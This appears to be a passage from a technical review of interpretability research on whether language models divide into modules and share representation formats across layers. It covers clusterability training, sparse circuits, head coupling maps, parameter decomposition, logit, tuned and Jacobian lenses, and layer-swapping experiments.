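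| Number of clusters | Chance | Pythia-70m as released | After two rounds of training for clusterability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

To get from the third column to the fourth, Golechha and colleagues added a reward for clusterability to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot \text{clusterability}$$

The clusters can be chosen arbitrarily, because neurons in a hidden layer are interchangeable before training. Golechha and colleagues grouped neighbouring neurons, and found no lasting advantage in starting from the algorithm's clusters instead. They trained a small transformer that learned addition modulo a prime perfectly, with every weight matrix fully separated into clusters. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, and Google's Gemma on chemistry questions.

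Golechha and colleagues then tested whether the clusters did different jobs. They switched off all clusters but one to see whether that cluster was sufficient, and switched off one cluster at a time to see whether it was necessary. In an image classifier with four clusters, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks. But when the ordinary classifier was divided in the same way, some of its groups also specialised in particular classes. In Gemma, clusters barely specialised by topic with or without the added reward, and the version trained for clusters performed worse.

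The results for GPT-2 are harder to interpret. With only one cluster of a layer active, the model trained for clusters got about 80% of the samples wrong, much worse than the ordinary model. This could mean that the clusters depend on each other, or that each handles only a few samples. A second measurement might have settled this, but the paper's main text and appendix interpret it in opposite ways.

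Training for clusters did have one benefit, which was smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues used an automated method that removes connections one after another while performance holds up, and counted the parameters left in the circuit for each image class. Circuits in the ordinary image classifier had on average 61% more parameters than those in the clustered one. By their count, the connections that the reward discourages make up only 0.37% of the network's parameters, so deleting them does not explain the whole difference. They found similar results for handwritten digits but did not test language models, where the method would take too much compute.

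Smaller circuits without more specialisation would be consistent with Béna and Goodman's finding that dividing a network's wiring into modules rarely makes the modules specialise. In the language models, clusters also had no particular pressure to take on one job, because each could receive information from all the others. The reward applied only to the matrices that carry information into and out of the neurons, so attention heads could still carry anything from one cluster's part of the residual stream to another's.

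Separating a layer into clusters also reduces its capacity. If a layer of n neurons can hold about e^(cn) nearly perpendicular directions, for some constant c, four separate clusters of n/4 neurons can hold only about 4e^(cn/4) in total. If cn is 20, the number falls from about 485 million to about 600. Golechha and colleagues present this as an advantage because it leaves fewer features for an interpreter to search through. It could also make a network that relies on superposition less likely to form separate clusters unless training rewards them.

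### Training with few connections

One can also limit the number of connections everywhere, instead of penalising those between chosen groups. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, they removed everything unnecessary for the task and examined the remaining circuit. The neurons in these circuits often matched natural concepts and had few enough connections between them for a person to follow.

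Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but made the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the OpenAI researchers had not managed to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 has.

A sparse network need not be modular. A grid where each node connects only to its four neighbours has few connections but no natural places to divide it. In the digit classifiers that Filan and colleagues pruned, 90% of the weights were zero, yet most of the remaining connection strength still crossed between groups. Sparse weights do make each behaviour easier to trace, whether or not the network separates into modules.

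### A map of the channels between components

Filan and colleagues' graph has edges between neurons in adjacent layers. That doesn't suit a transformer, whose components communicate through the residual stream, so a neuron in layer 2 can pass information directly to a head in layer 9. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured how closely the directions that one component writes to match the directions that a later one reads from. If W is the matrix with which the first component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which the second reads from it, their coupling coefficient is

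$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the reader receives nothing the writer sends, and 1 if both use only one direction and it is the same. Elhage and colleagues had already used this score for pairs of heads in small models. Wang computed it for every pair of components that could communicate, which for the largest model meant about 130 billion pairs.

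A neuron has one reading direction and one writing direction, so for two neurons C is the absolute cosine of the angle between the first neuron's writing direction and the second's reading direction. Heads use many directions, so for heads C² is a weighted average of squared cosines, in which strongly used directions count more. If a writer uses a single direction, and the reader has 80% of its squared weight on that direction and 20% on a perpendicular one, then C² = 0.8 and C ≈ 0.89.

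Random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular, so some coupling arises by chance. Wang proved that if one side is randomly rotated, the average value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream, whatever the two matrices are. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, so the chance level for C is √(1/768) ≈ 0.036. Two neurons with C = 0.3 are about 8 standard deviations above chance when measured on the cosine, and about 48 when measured on its square (0.09, against a chance average of 0.0013 with a standard deviation of 0.0018). None of GPT-2's 623 million neuron pairs should reach 0.3 by chance, but 26,100 do. The neurons in the most strongly coupled pairs, with C of at least 0.5, also tended to be active together on ordinary text.

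Pairs of attention heads departed from chance much more often. A head can use an earlier head's output to decide what to look for, to decide which positions match, or as the content to copy. Averaged over these three uses, between 70% and 89% of head pairs in each of seven models were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in a randomly initialised model. Many of these pairs were below chance, meaning that their subspaces were closer to perpendicular than random ones would be. For the content that heads copy, 65% of GPT-2's pairs were below chance and 25% were above. In two Pythia models whose developers published intermediate versions, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the below-chance overlap developed later.

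These percentages are less informative than they look, because random orientation is a weak comparison. If all heads concentrated on the same part of the stream, most pairs would be above chance even if no pair had its own channel. To decide which pairs to link, Wang therefore compared each pair with the typical pair of the same kind at the same distance in layers. In GPT-2, 1,051 of 28,512 possible links between heads passed this stricter test.

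A standard algorithm divided the linked heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. The division's modularity score Q was 0.28, between the scores of Clune and colleagues' networks with and without a connection cost, though scores for such different networks are only roughly comparable. One community of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's known induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, which lets a model repeat a sequence it has just read.

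To test what this community does, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Nobody can predict the first half, but a model that can copy predicts the second half almost perfectly. Replacing the output of all 30 heads with their average removed 94.7% of that improvement. Removing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed about 2%. Smaller ablations gave the following results:

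| Heads removed from GPT-2 | Share of copying lost |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| One head that feeds them information about the previous token | 1.9% |
| The other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% |
| Those 24 and the previous-token head together | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 94.7% |

The value in the fourth row is far larger than the sum of those in the second and third, so the previous-token head and the other 24 can partly replace each other. Testing heads one at a time would have missed most of these heads. A map made only from weights found a group of heads that matter together, which is better evidence for a module than tight connections alone.

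The evidence is weaker in other ways. Wang chose this community because the function of its induction heads was already known, and did not test the functions of the other four, so there is no double dissociation. Removing the community also made ordinary text harder to predict, though copying helps predict ordinary text too. The results were similar in the medium-sized GPT-2, but in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia the community contained 443 of 1,024 heads, which is too many to call a specialised part. In GPT-Neo, random removals did nearly as much damage, so that model provides no evidence either way.

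Wang also looked for stream directions that many heads use. The method adds up each direction's coupling with every head, takes the ten most widely used directions, and picks the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about words. Deleting these two directions throughout the network removed 82% to 96% of copying in six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. But the deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats in the Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so these models could hardly predict text afterwards. The effect was more specific to copying in the small and large versions of GPT-2, where the loss rose by 1.6 and 1.3 nats.

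The map shows only which connections the weights permit. Even if two heads are strongly coupled, one may write nothing on most inputs, or write something that has no effect on the other. A high C also doesn't show what a message means, or whether its encoding stays the same from layer to layer.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Every method so far sorts whole neurons or heads into groups. If one function is spread over all the neurons, no grouping will isolate it. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting the network's weights into a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

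The three-colour example of superposition from earlier shows how this works. The network stores red, green and blue as the columns of one matrix, and reads them back with the same matrix turned on its side, followed by a ReLU:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

W is the sum of three matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros elsewhere. If the input is pure red, removing the green and blue matrices doesn't change the output, because the ReLU already sets their readings to zero. There are three matrices although the stored vector has only two dimensions, so the method can handle features in superposition. It also doesn't require deciding which neurons belong together, which would be hard here because the first neuron takes part in all three colours and the second in green and blue.

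For a network that nobody understands, the parts have to be found by training. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first method of this kind. It gave every part as many numbers as the whole network, and its users had to guess in advance how many parts each input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these full-sized parts with small ones, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction in a single weight matrix. For every input, a small additional network estimates each part's importance g, between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the part by

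$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 stays as it is, and a part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training adjusts the parts so that the altered network still gives the original output and the parts add up to the original weights, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. An importance can therefore stay high only if the network really needs the part.

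Shrinking the parts by random amounts is a stricter test than deleting all the unneeded ones together. If two parts judged unneeded cancelled each other out, deleting both would do no harm, but deleting only one would. Parts count as unimportant only if removing any combination of them does no harm.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method only on toy networks whose correct decomposition they believed they knew. One stored five features in two dimensions, as in the pentagon that Elhage, Hume and colleagues had found. Given 20 parts, the method used five, one per feature, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, spreading each function over many neurons. The method found 100 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function. When the neurons were divided between two or three layers, each function's parts extended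 over all the layers.

The results for the toy networks also depended on the method. The earlier technique split the weights leading out of the 50 neurons into 100 parts, while the new one treated them as a single mechanism that the network uses on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen setting. Their own results for the deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

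Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Randomly shrinking parts can miss harmful combinations. For example, if two parts can each do the same job, the model fails only when both are nearly gone, which rarely happens by chance among thousands of parts. The new version therefore searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most, and trains the parts to withstand it.

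Many of the resulting parts had recognisable roles. In the attention layers, two parts together detected the word "it" followed by certain forms of verbs like "is". Parts in these layers typically spanned several heads, which is more evidence that a single head is the wrong unit. The team traced how parts work together to choose a gendered pronoun and to close a bracket. They also edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

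These parts are much smaller than the modules Ruthenis has in mind, such as a planner. The 2026 paper includes a procedure for combining parts into larger ones, but the team rarely used it because they could usually understand the small parts without it. The method also assumes some modularity from the start, namely that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a network without this property couldn't be divided into functional units at all. A successful decomposition supports the assumption for the model being decomposed, but the evidence so far covers one small language model.

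### What counts as a module

The methods differ in what they divide and in what they require of a module.

| Method | What it divides | What a module would be | Connection to function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised cut | Neurons | A group that keeps most of its connection strength inside | None in the definition |
| Training for clusterability | Neurons, in groups chosen beforehand | A group with almost no weights leading out of it | None in the definition; no extra specialisation found |
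| Communication map | Attention heads | A community with unusually well-matched reading and writing directions | Ablation confirmed one function |
| Parameter decomposition | The weights themselves | Parts that the network needs on the same inputs | Part of the definition |
| Sparse weights | Nothing; it limits connections | No modules, only a small circuit for each task | Each circuit belongs to a task by construction |

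These definitions can give very different results for the same network. In the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, each neuron contributes to many functions, so any division of the neurons splits most of the functions, and a graph method would probably put all the neurons in one cluster. Parameter decomposition finds 100 distinct mechanisms in the same weights. Conversely, two halves of a network with no connections between them have a perfect n-cut, even if both perform the same computation on every input.

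Simon's test measures how strongly the parts interact, while parameter decomposition identifies which inputs need which parts. Parts that the network never needs at the same time can hardly interfere with each other. But parts that it needs together may depend on each other heavily, and a decomposition can succeed without limiting that dependence. Weak interaction and an identifiable job therefore need separate tests. Wang's copying community comes closest to passing both in a language model, but only for one ability in fairly small models.

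## Whether different layers use the same format

Wang's map does not show whether a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. Researchers have tested this mainly by applying a tool built for one layer to another, and by swapping layers.

### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

The simplest test uses a translation step that every language model already contains. At the end of the network, the unembedding matrix W_U holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a token by how far the final stream vector points along its direction. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies this step to the stream at an earlier layer ℓ:

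$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Because each layer only adds to the stream, the result is what the model would output if all later updates were zero.

Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, "cat" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "dog" has (0, 1, 0). We can ignore layer normalisation here. If a late layer's vector is (2, 5, 1), the logit lens gives "dog" a score of 5 and "cat" a score of 2, and small later updates won't change the order. If an early layer's vector is (0.1, 0.2, 4), "dog" scores 0.2 and "cat" scores 0.1. Most of that vector lies along the third dimension, which neither word uses, so the lens misses it.

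In GPT-2, the lens's guesses approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the lens does much worse on other models. On a sample text, it gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For two other models, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. It also systematically favoured some words. In GPT-Neo, the lens's average distribution over words differed from the model's real one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the real outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

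Belrose and colleagues give two reasons. Later layers may add a roughly constant vector that the lens leaves out, and the directions in which the stream varies change with depth. In Pythia 12B, these directions differed more the further apart two layers were, even without two extreme dimensions that first appear at layer 4. Their tuned lens corrects for both by fitting a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

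$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens trains a translator for each layer's activations, without changing the model, so that the prediction decoded from them matches the model's final output as closely as possible. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model tested.

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of stopping a model's computation early, reports results for layer 12 of the 24 in a small Qwen2.5 model. When the unembedding was applied directly, the acceptance rate of the early guesses was 0.3% to 1.4%, depending on the text. With a fitted matrix, it was 61% to 78%. So halfway through the network, the stream already carries a lot of information about the next word, but in a form the unembedding can't use.

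The need for translators shows that the format changes between layers, but the change seems gradual. A translator fitted to one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger for layers whose activations varied in more directions.

Like any probe, a translator may use information that the model does not. Belrose and colleagues checked for this by finding the directions that most influenced the tuned lens and removing them from the model's own activations. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

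### Why the middle layers use other directions

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) argues that the difference between middle and final layers has a function and is not just an obstacle that training happened to create. Oskin trained nine transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional stream, and analysed the five that were usable. At every layer, the vectors that attention added were nearly perpendicular to the final prediction, at angles between 75° and 96°.

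An attention head averages information from several positions, each of which has its own next word to predict. If the averaged vectors carried those predictions along the word directions, the head would blur them together. Oskin tested this by rotating the vectors that heads copy by 10° towards the word directions. This raised the model's error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size did. When each position kept its own rotated vector, with no averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05.

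The answer also appears late. On average, the final prediction became the logit lens's top choice and stayed there from layer 9.2 of 12. At 39% of positions, this happened only at the last layer. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation explained only 38% of the change in the stream, and most of the resulting vector was new. The logit lens therefore fails at early layers because the working content lies in other directions and the answer isn't yet in the stream.

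### A shared working space with changing frames

In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, September 2026), a follow-up on the same kind of model, Oskin measured how many dimensions the layers use, with the participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here λ_i is the variance of the activations along the i-th of a set of perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If one has variance 9 and the other 1, the ratio is 100/82 ≈ 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along the first.

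The activations of layers 8 to 11 together had a ratio of about 183, out of 768 dimensions, while the largest single layer had about 175. Oskin estimates that the four layers would need about 600 dimensions if each had its own subspace, so the layers share one working subspace. The ratio depends on the method. These figures leave out a few coordinates with very high variance. The earlier paper found a ratio of only about ten in the middle layers, probably because it kept those coordinates.

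Layers can share a subspace without sharing a format. In the sculpture example, the messages (3, 5) and (−5, 3) use the same two dimensions but different codes. Oskin therefore also measured how each layer represents the same token, by putting the token at a fixed position in many different texts and averaging what the layer's neurons receive. Repeating this for many tokens gives a table for each layer, which Oskin calls the layer's own frame.

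The choice of frame matters a lot for interpreting a neuron. Oskin found the eight tokens, out of 512 common ones, that activated each neuron most, and then tried to predict them from the neuron's weights. Comparing the weights with the model's output vocabulary identified 7% of these tokens, against 1.6% expected by chance, while comparing them with the layer's own table identified 58.9%. The method worked only for the strongest tokens and did worse than chance at predicting the top 256.

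Links between components had the same problem. When Oskin described the writer in terms of the output vocabulary and the reader in its own layer's frame, the link between them scored −0.02, as if they were unconnected. With both in the reader's frame, the link scored +0.28 and beat a random control in 76% of cases. Wang's coupling scores avoid this mismatch because they multiply the writer's and reader's weights without translating either into words.

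What a layer adds to the stream stays there, so none of this means that the stream re-encodes old messages. Oskin added a chosen direction to the stream at 10% of positions and compared it with the resulting change at the output. The cosine between the two was 0.11 when the direction was added before layer 2, and between 0.33 and 0.81, depending on the kind of direction, when it was added before layer 11.

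The cosine can fall to 0.11 even if the original message is fully intact, because later layers may add their own responses to it. For example, if the added vector is (1, 0) and later layers respond by adding (0, 9), the total change is (1, 9), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 1/√82 ≈ 0.11. Two results suggest that this is roughly what happens. Random directions, which no component had learned to read, survived best at every depth. And when a vector was added before layer 3, the change three layers later was closer to the original direction (0.70) than to a copy rotated along with the stream (0.60).

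So an old message mostly keeps its code, while the layers' representations of the same token change quickly. Measured by the median angle, a layer's table turned 56° from one layer to the next, but the stream's activations turned only 10° to 18°, except for a jump of 81° at the first step. The change in the representations is also partly predictable. In the earlier paper, a single rotation for each layer, fitted to ordinary activations, predicted where a set of concept directions would move with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they did not move. Someone who knew the code for those concepts at one layer could calculate much of it for the next.

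Oskin also built a private channel. A new attention head at layer 8 responded to the word "did" by writing a random direction, and a new neuron at layer 10 read that direction and promoted the word "good". Where the head fired, "good" rose from rank 920 to rank 3 among the model's predictions. This supports the earlier argument that a code between one writer and one reader can be arbitrary. The main limit on such circuits was how accurately Oskin had measured the message as it arrived, mixed with everything the layers in between had added.

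### Numbers, a format that lasts

Numbers are the clearest example of content with a consistent format across layers. Language models represent a number roughly as many clock hands that turn at different speeds. For example, if one hand makes a full turn every 10 units and another every 1,000, the number 37 puts the first at 7/10 of a turn and the second at 37/1,000. The fast hand gives the last digit and the slow one gives the approximate size.

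Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, built a probe around this structure. It multiplies an activation x by a fitted matrix W and scores every candidate n from 0 to 999:

$$\mathrm{score}(n) = \sum_i a_i\,\sin(\varphi_i + f_i n)\,(Wx)_i$$

The probe also learns the size a_i, starting point φ_i and speed f_i of each wave, and it predicts the n with the highest score. Štefánik and colleagues fitted probes to six models on numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes and medical codes, and tested them on numbers left out of the probes' training.

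In the smallest Llama model, a probe fitted to one layer read numbers accurately at nearly every other layer, near or far, except the first and last. In all six models, probes fitted to all layers but one reached nearly 100% accuracy on the missing layer when it was an intermediate one. This second test is a stricter check of whether layers share a format, because a probe fitted to many layers can't rely on the quirks of one.

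A probe could read the same number at layers 5 and 15 because the number entered the stream early and nothing removed it. Štefánik and colleagues attribute the consistency mainly to the residual stream. But they also found that attention's output largely broke the wave pattern and that the neurons after it restored much of it, so some components also write numbers in the common format. Moving a model's activations towards the pattern for the right answer fixed up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division, so later layers must use the pattern.

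The study also shows that general-purpose lenses can miss information that is present in activations. Models split a long number into several tokens, and the last token's activation carries information about the earlier ones. The wave probe recovered the token just before the last with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens recovered number tokens at most about 50% of the time, and none from more than two positions back, so anyone who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had discarded most of the number.

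### Meanings shared across languages

A multilingual model could likewise have separate codes for "dog" and its Japanese translation, or a common one. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 1,000 questions in each of five languages. In the early layers, the activations formed a separate cluster for each language. The clusters moved closer together towards the middle layers and separated again in the final layers. Japanese and Korean never fully merged with English, while Dutch and Italian stayed close to it throughout.

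Tezuka and Inoue then looked for neurons that move activations into the common region. Switching off the 1,000 neurons that did this most, 0.2% of the total, removed most of the extra similarity between sentences with the same meaning in different languages. The effect was weaker for Dutch and Italian, and switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers did almost nothing. The neurons that move activations from the common region back to a particular language were mostly in the last layer.

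Other work finds the same rise and fall. *LASA* (2026), on making safety training work across languages, reports that grouping by meaning is strongest in intermediate layers, where grouping by language is weakest. *Beyond Language* (2026) reports the same pattern for concepts expressed in different forms. Probes identified which of 18 concepts an activation represented across a change of form with up to 60.3% accuracy, compared with 5.6% by chance. Neurons whose activity did not depend on form were most common in middle layers.

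Interventions give stronger evidence than similar clusters, which may not affect the output. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on fifteen languages and four models in which interventions on a mechanism found in one language, such as the one for subject–verb agreement, also worked in others. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes earlier work that transplanted concepts between languages and showed that the shared space affects what a model writes. But *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) found that how much models share concepts between English and Mandarin depends heavily on their training.

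These results concern a code that different languages share at one depth. They don't show that layers 12 and 18 use the same code, since each layer could have its own code that works for every language. They do agree with the number study that the format changes most at the two ends of the network.

### Exchanging layers

If two layers used very different formats, replacing one with the other should ruin the model. By 2024, there was evidence that middle layers tolerate substantial changes. ShortGPT, which introduced a method for shrinking models by deleting layers, found that the middle layers changed the residual stream least. Another 2024 study, summarised in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), divided the layers into four successive phases: combining tokens into words, building features, forming candidate predictions, and suppressing irrelevant ones. Layers in the same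 phase might therefore be able to replace each other.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) separates two tests that earlier work often conflated. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one computation runs twice and the other not at all. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both still run, but in a different order. Both tests measure the effect by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change.

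The effect of replacing one layer with another varied a lot between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing a layer with its neighbour gave a divergence below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 neighbouring pairs, while in Qwen3-8B no pair was below 0.10. In GPT-2 Medium, 98 of the 276 possible pairs had a replacement divergence below 0.10, but every pair that included the first or last layer was above 2. Interchange was never more disruptive than replacement.

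Garcia also used each measure to choose which layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, and compared the measures with CKA, a standard score for how similar two layers' activations are. The table shows how much the deletions raised perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts text less well.

| How the layers were chosen | One layer deleted | Three layers deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | +2.5% | +10.2% or +15.3%, depending on spacing |
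| A random choice | +6.6% | +17.2% |
| CKA | +9.6% | +24.3% |
| Replacement | +11.2% | +48.1% |

Choosing which layers to delete by how similar their activations were worked worse than choosing at random, though Garcia's control used only one random draw. Two layers can produce similar activations in the residual stream while computing different things. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, interchange and replacement led to about equally good deletions.

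Low interchange scores are weaker evidence for a common format than they seem. If g_i(x) is what layer i adds to a stream x, running layer i before layer j gives

$$x + g_i(x) + g_j\big(x + g_i(x)\big)$$

If layer j hardly responds to what layer i has written, the result of applying both layers is close to x + g_i(x) + g_j(x), which is the same in either order. Garcia interprets low scores as a sign that the two layers' contributions are nearly independent. Such layers may barely communicate, so swapping them reveals little about the format of messages between them. But both layers must still be able to read what earlier layers wrote from either position. This fits both Oskin's finding that old messages mostly stay in place and the slow change that Belrose and colleagues measured.

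### From one model to another

Someone who has learned one model's format might hope to use it on another. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tried to align five small models from different developers: four transformers and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. They gave all five the same short texts and averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each text. They then reduced each set of vectors to its 100 most important dimensions and rotated the sets to match each other as closely as possible.

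The match was tested on texts that had played no part in the fitting. A test succeeded if a text's vector from one model was closer to the same text's vector from another model than to any of 31 other candidates. The success rate at the final layer was 91% on one set of texts and 93% on a second, against 3% by chance. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through the models, it was only 26% to 40%. Unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models raised it to between 56% and 67% at those depths, so the middle layers do correspond to some extent, but not through a simple rotation.

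The final layers of different models can be expected to align, since each model is preparing to predict the next word of the same text, but the middle layers have no such common target. The aligned space also worked less well for mathematical expressions, where matching found the right one of ten candidates only 30% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary prose full of numbers. Gabriel and colleagues fitted each rotation on just 128 texts, so more data might improve the alignment of the middle layers.

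Differences in architecture or training data can't be the only cause. Two of Oskin's models had the same design and learned from the same text, starting from different random weights. After Oskin aligned them by their output directions, their concepts still lay in frames about 90° apart, no closer than those of unrelated models, as expected from the matrix example.

Some structure recurs between models. Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models from three families and found that all of them relied on the same 63 wave frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff at which the models agreed perfectly. The models agreed much less on ordinary tokens. Their codes for numbers are similar in form, so someone who knew that form would know what kind of probe to build, but would still have to fit the matrix W for each model.

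### How often someone would have to learn the format

Ruthenis's proposal depends on learning a format once and then using it widely. Within one model, that is a reasonable approximation over most of the middle layers for content that stays in the residual stream, such as numbers. It fails at the first and last layers, and it can fail badly for a neuron's inputs unless one uses the layer's own frame.

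If the format changes between layers, people may not have to do much extra work, because a computer can fit the translation. For a 12-layer model with a 768-dimensional stream, the matrices in a full set of tuned-lens translators contain 12 × 768² ≈ 7 million numbers, compared with the 125 million parameters of Oskin's models. The Jacobian lens, covered in the next section, also corrects for changes between layers. But a translator that learns from the model's output keeps mainly what affects the next word, which may be why the tuned lens did so poorly on long numbers.

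The codes for the middle layers have to be learned again for each independently trained model, but they transfer more easily when one model descends from another. Belrose and colleagues used translators from the language model LLaMA on Vicuna, a chat model made by training LLaMA further. At worst, these translators were 0.3 bits per byte less accurate than ones fitted to Vicuna itself.

Developers might also choose part of the format before training. Because the choice of axes was arbitrary, Oskin picked a set at random and added a training penalty that encouraged the early and middle layers to use them. The models adopted those axes with no loss of quality. Interpreters would then know in advance which directions to examine, but they would still have to find out which concept each one represented.

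## The J-space: a format that many components read

A code can persist from layer to layer and still be read by only one component, in which case learning it would reveal little. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for a format in which Claude models write a concept once and then use it for many tasks. This is the closest test so far of whether many components read the same code. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, so outsiders can check the findings only on other models. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through the network.

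The idea comes from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars published in 1988 to explain why people can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains process. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, summarises the theory. The brain contains many specialised modules, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. A small selection of their results enters a shared channel, the workspace, which every module can read. The workspace has limited capacity, so results compete to enter it. People can talk about the information in the workspace, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. Other processing, such as the control of posture, runs without the workspace.

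The theory describes modules, an interface and a common format. Gurnee and colleagues looked for the interface and the format, but do not claim that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

### Building the Jacobian lens

Neuroscientists often rely on people's reports to find out what has entered the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues likewise looked for activations that a language model could express in words, even if it wasn't about to do so. The logit lens shows which words the model would predict next if the later layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how the later layers would turn an activation into words on average, either immediately or later in the text.

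The estimate starts with the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change to the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t changes the final vector, the stream at the end of the network at the same position or a later one, t′. For very small changes, this relationship is linear. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final vector rises as the j-th number of the layer-ℓ vector rises.

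Each Jacobian belongs to one pair of positions in one text. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over such pairs in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies an activation by this average matrix. It then applies the model's usual last steps, which are normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U that scores every token in the vocabulary:

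$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so the result is a ranked list of tokens.

A stream with two dimensions shows why the average matters. Let the vocabulary be "spider", with the output direction (1, 0), and "legs", with (0, 1), and ignore normalisation. Suppose two texts give these Jacobians:

$$J^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0.5&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0.5&-3\end{pmatrix},\qquad J = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

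The last matrix is the average of the Jacobians from the two texts. For the activation (0.1, 3), the logit lens gives "legs" a score of 3 and "spider" 0.1. The Jacobian from the first text alone gives "spider" 6 and "legs" 9.05, perhaps because a question about legs came later in that text. The average gives "spider" 6 and "legs" 0.05. Averaging keeps the effect that the activation has in both texts and cancels the effect that depends on context.

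Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a lens vector, the direction in layer ℓ for one token. In the example, the lens vector for "spider" is (0, 2). Every layer has its own lens vectors, so the method allows for the gradual change of format that Belrose and colleagues found. Between layers 38 and 58 of Sonnet 4.5, the cosine similarity between lens vectors and the matching output directions rises from near zero to about 0.7.

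The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, and its readings differ from those of the Jacobian lens. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate "Mars", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit and tuned lenses at predicting the next token, but better than both at finding known intermediates on all six kinds of prompt they tried.

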